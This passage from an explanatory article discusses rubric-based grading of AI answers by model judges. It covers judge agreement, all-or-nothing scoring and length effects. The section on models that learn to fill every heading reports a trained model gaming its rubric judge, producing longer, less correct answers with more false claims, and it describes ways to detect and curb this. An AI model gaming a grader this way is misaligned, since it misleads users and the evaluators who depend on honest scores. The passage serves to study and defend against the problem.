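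A high rate of agreement with experts can hide such mistakes. The judges in the study by Ismail and colleagues matched the expert's verdict on 92.8–94.6% of criteria. That figure may be too high, because the clinician reconsidered a verdict whenever at least two of the three judges disagreed with it. It also doesn't show whether, in the remaining disagreements, the judges mostly missed omissions or flagged omissions that weren't there.

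#### Models that learn to fill every heading

A list of criteria becomes less reliable once developers train a model on it. In one run, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model on medical questions, with a fairly accurate judge and lists of criteria providing the reward. Stronger judges given the lists preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of the questions. Without the lists, the same kind of judges preferred the original model's answers for 78.4%.

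After training, the model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 1.02 lower for overall quality. They also became longer and contained more false claims. In the lists, about 90% of the weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. These results come from a 7-billion-parameter model and were scored by model judges, so larger models might respond differently.

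The equivalent in mathematics would be an answer with a heading for every required result and a confidently worded but empty paragraph under each. The mark "stated without support" is meant to catch this, but it works only if the grader checks the arguments. Hiding the list from the model and reporting errors alongside completeness also help. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that HealthBench Professional, a later version of HealthBench with 525 cases, adjusts its scores for length because an answer's length can influence automatic grading.

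For developers who do train on such lists, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a warning sign. Every 20 training steps, the researchers had the training judge and a stronger judge grade new answers, and measured how often the stronger judge rejected criteria that the training judge had credited. If that rate rises, the model is probably learning to satisfy the training judge instead of the criteria.

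#### All-or-nothing scores that hide progress

*TCMQA* (2026), a test of traditional Chinese medicine, includes 2,386 questions with several correct options, 3.5 on average. Qwen3.5-2B named only 1.84 options per question. About 81% of those were correct, but it found just 42% of the correct options. Under a rule that requires the exact set, Qwen3.5-2B could get the same score as a model that picks options at random. The per-part score shows that Qwen3.5-2B clearly does better than random guessing.

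Strict scores also magnify a judge's mistakes, because one wrong rejection can change the all-parts score from 1 to 0. The tasks in *GDP.xlsx* have about 11 criteria each. If a judge wrongly rejected each satisfied criterion 2% of the time, independently, about 20% of perfect answers would fail (1 − 0.98¹¹). A person should therefore recheck answers that fail only one criterion.
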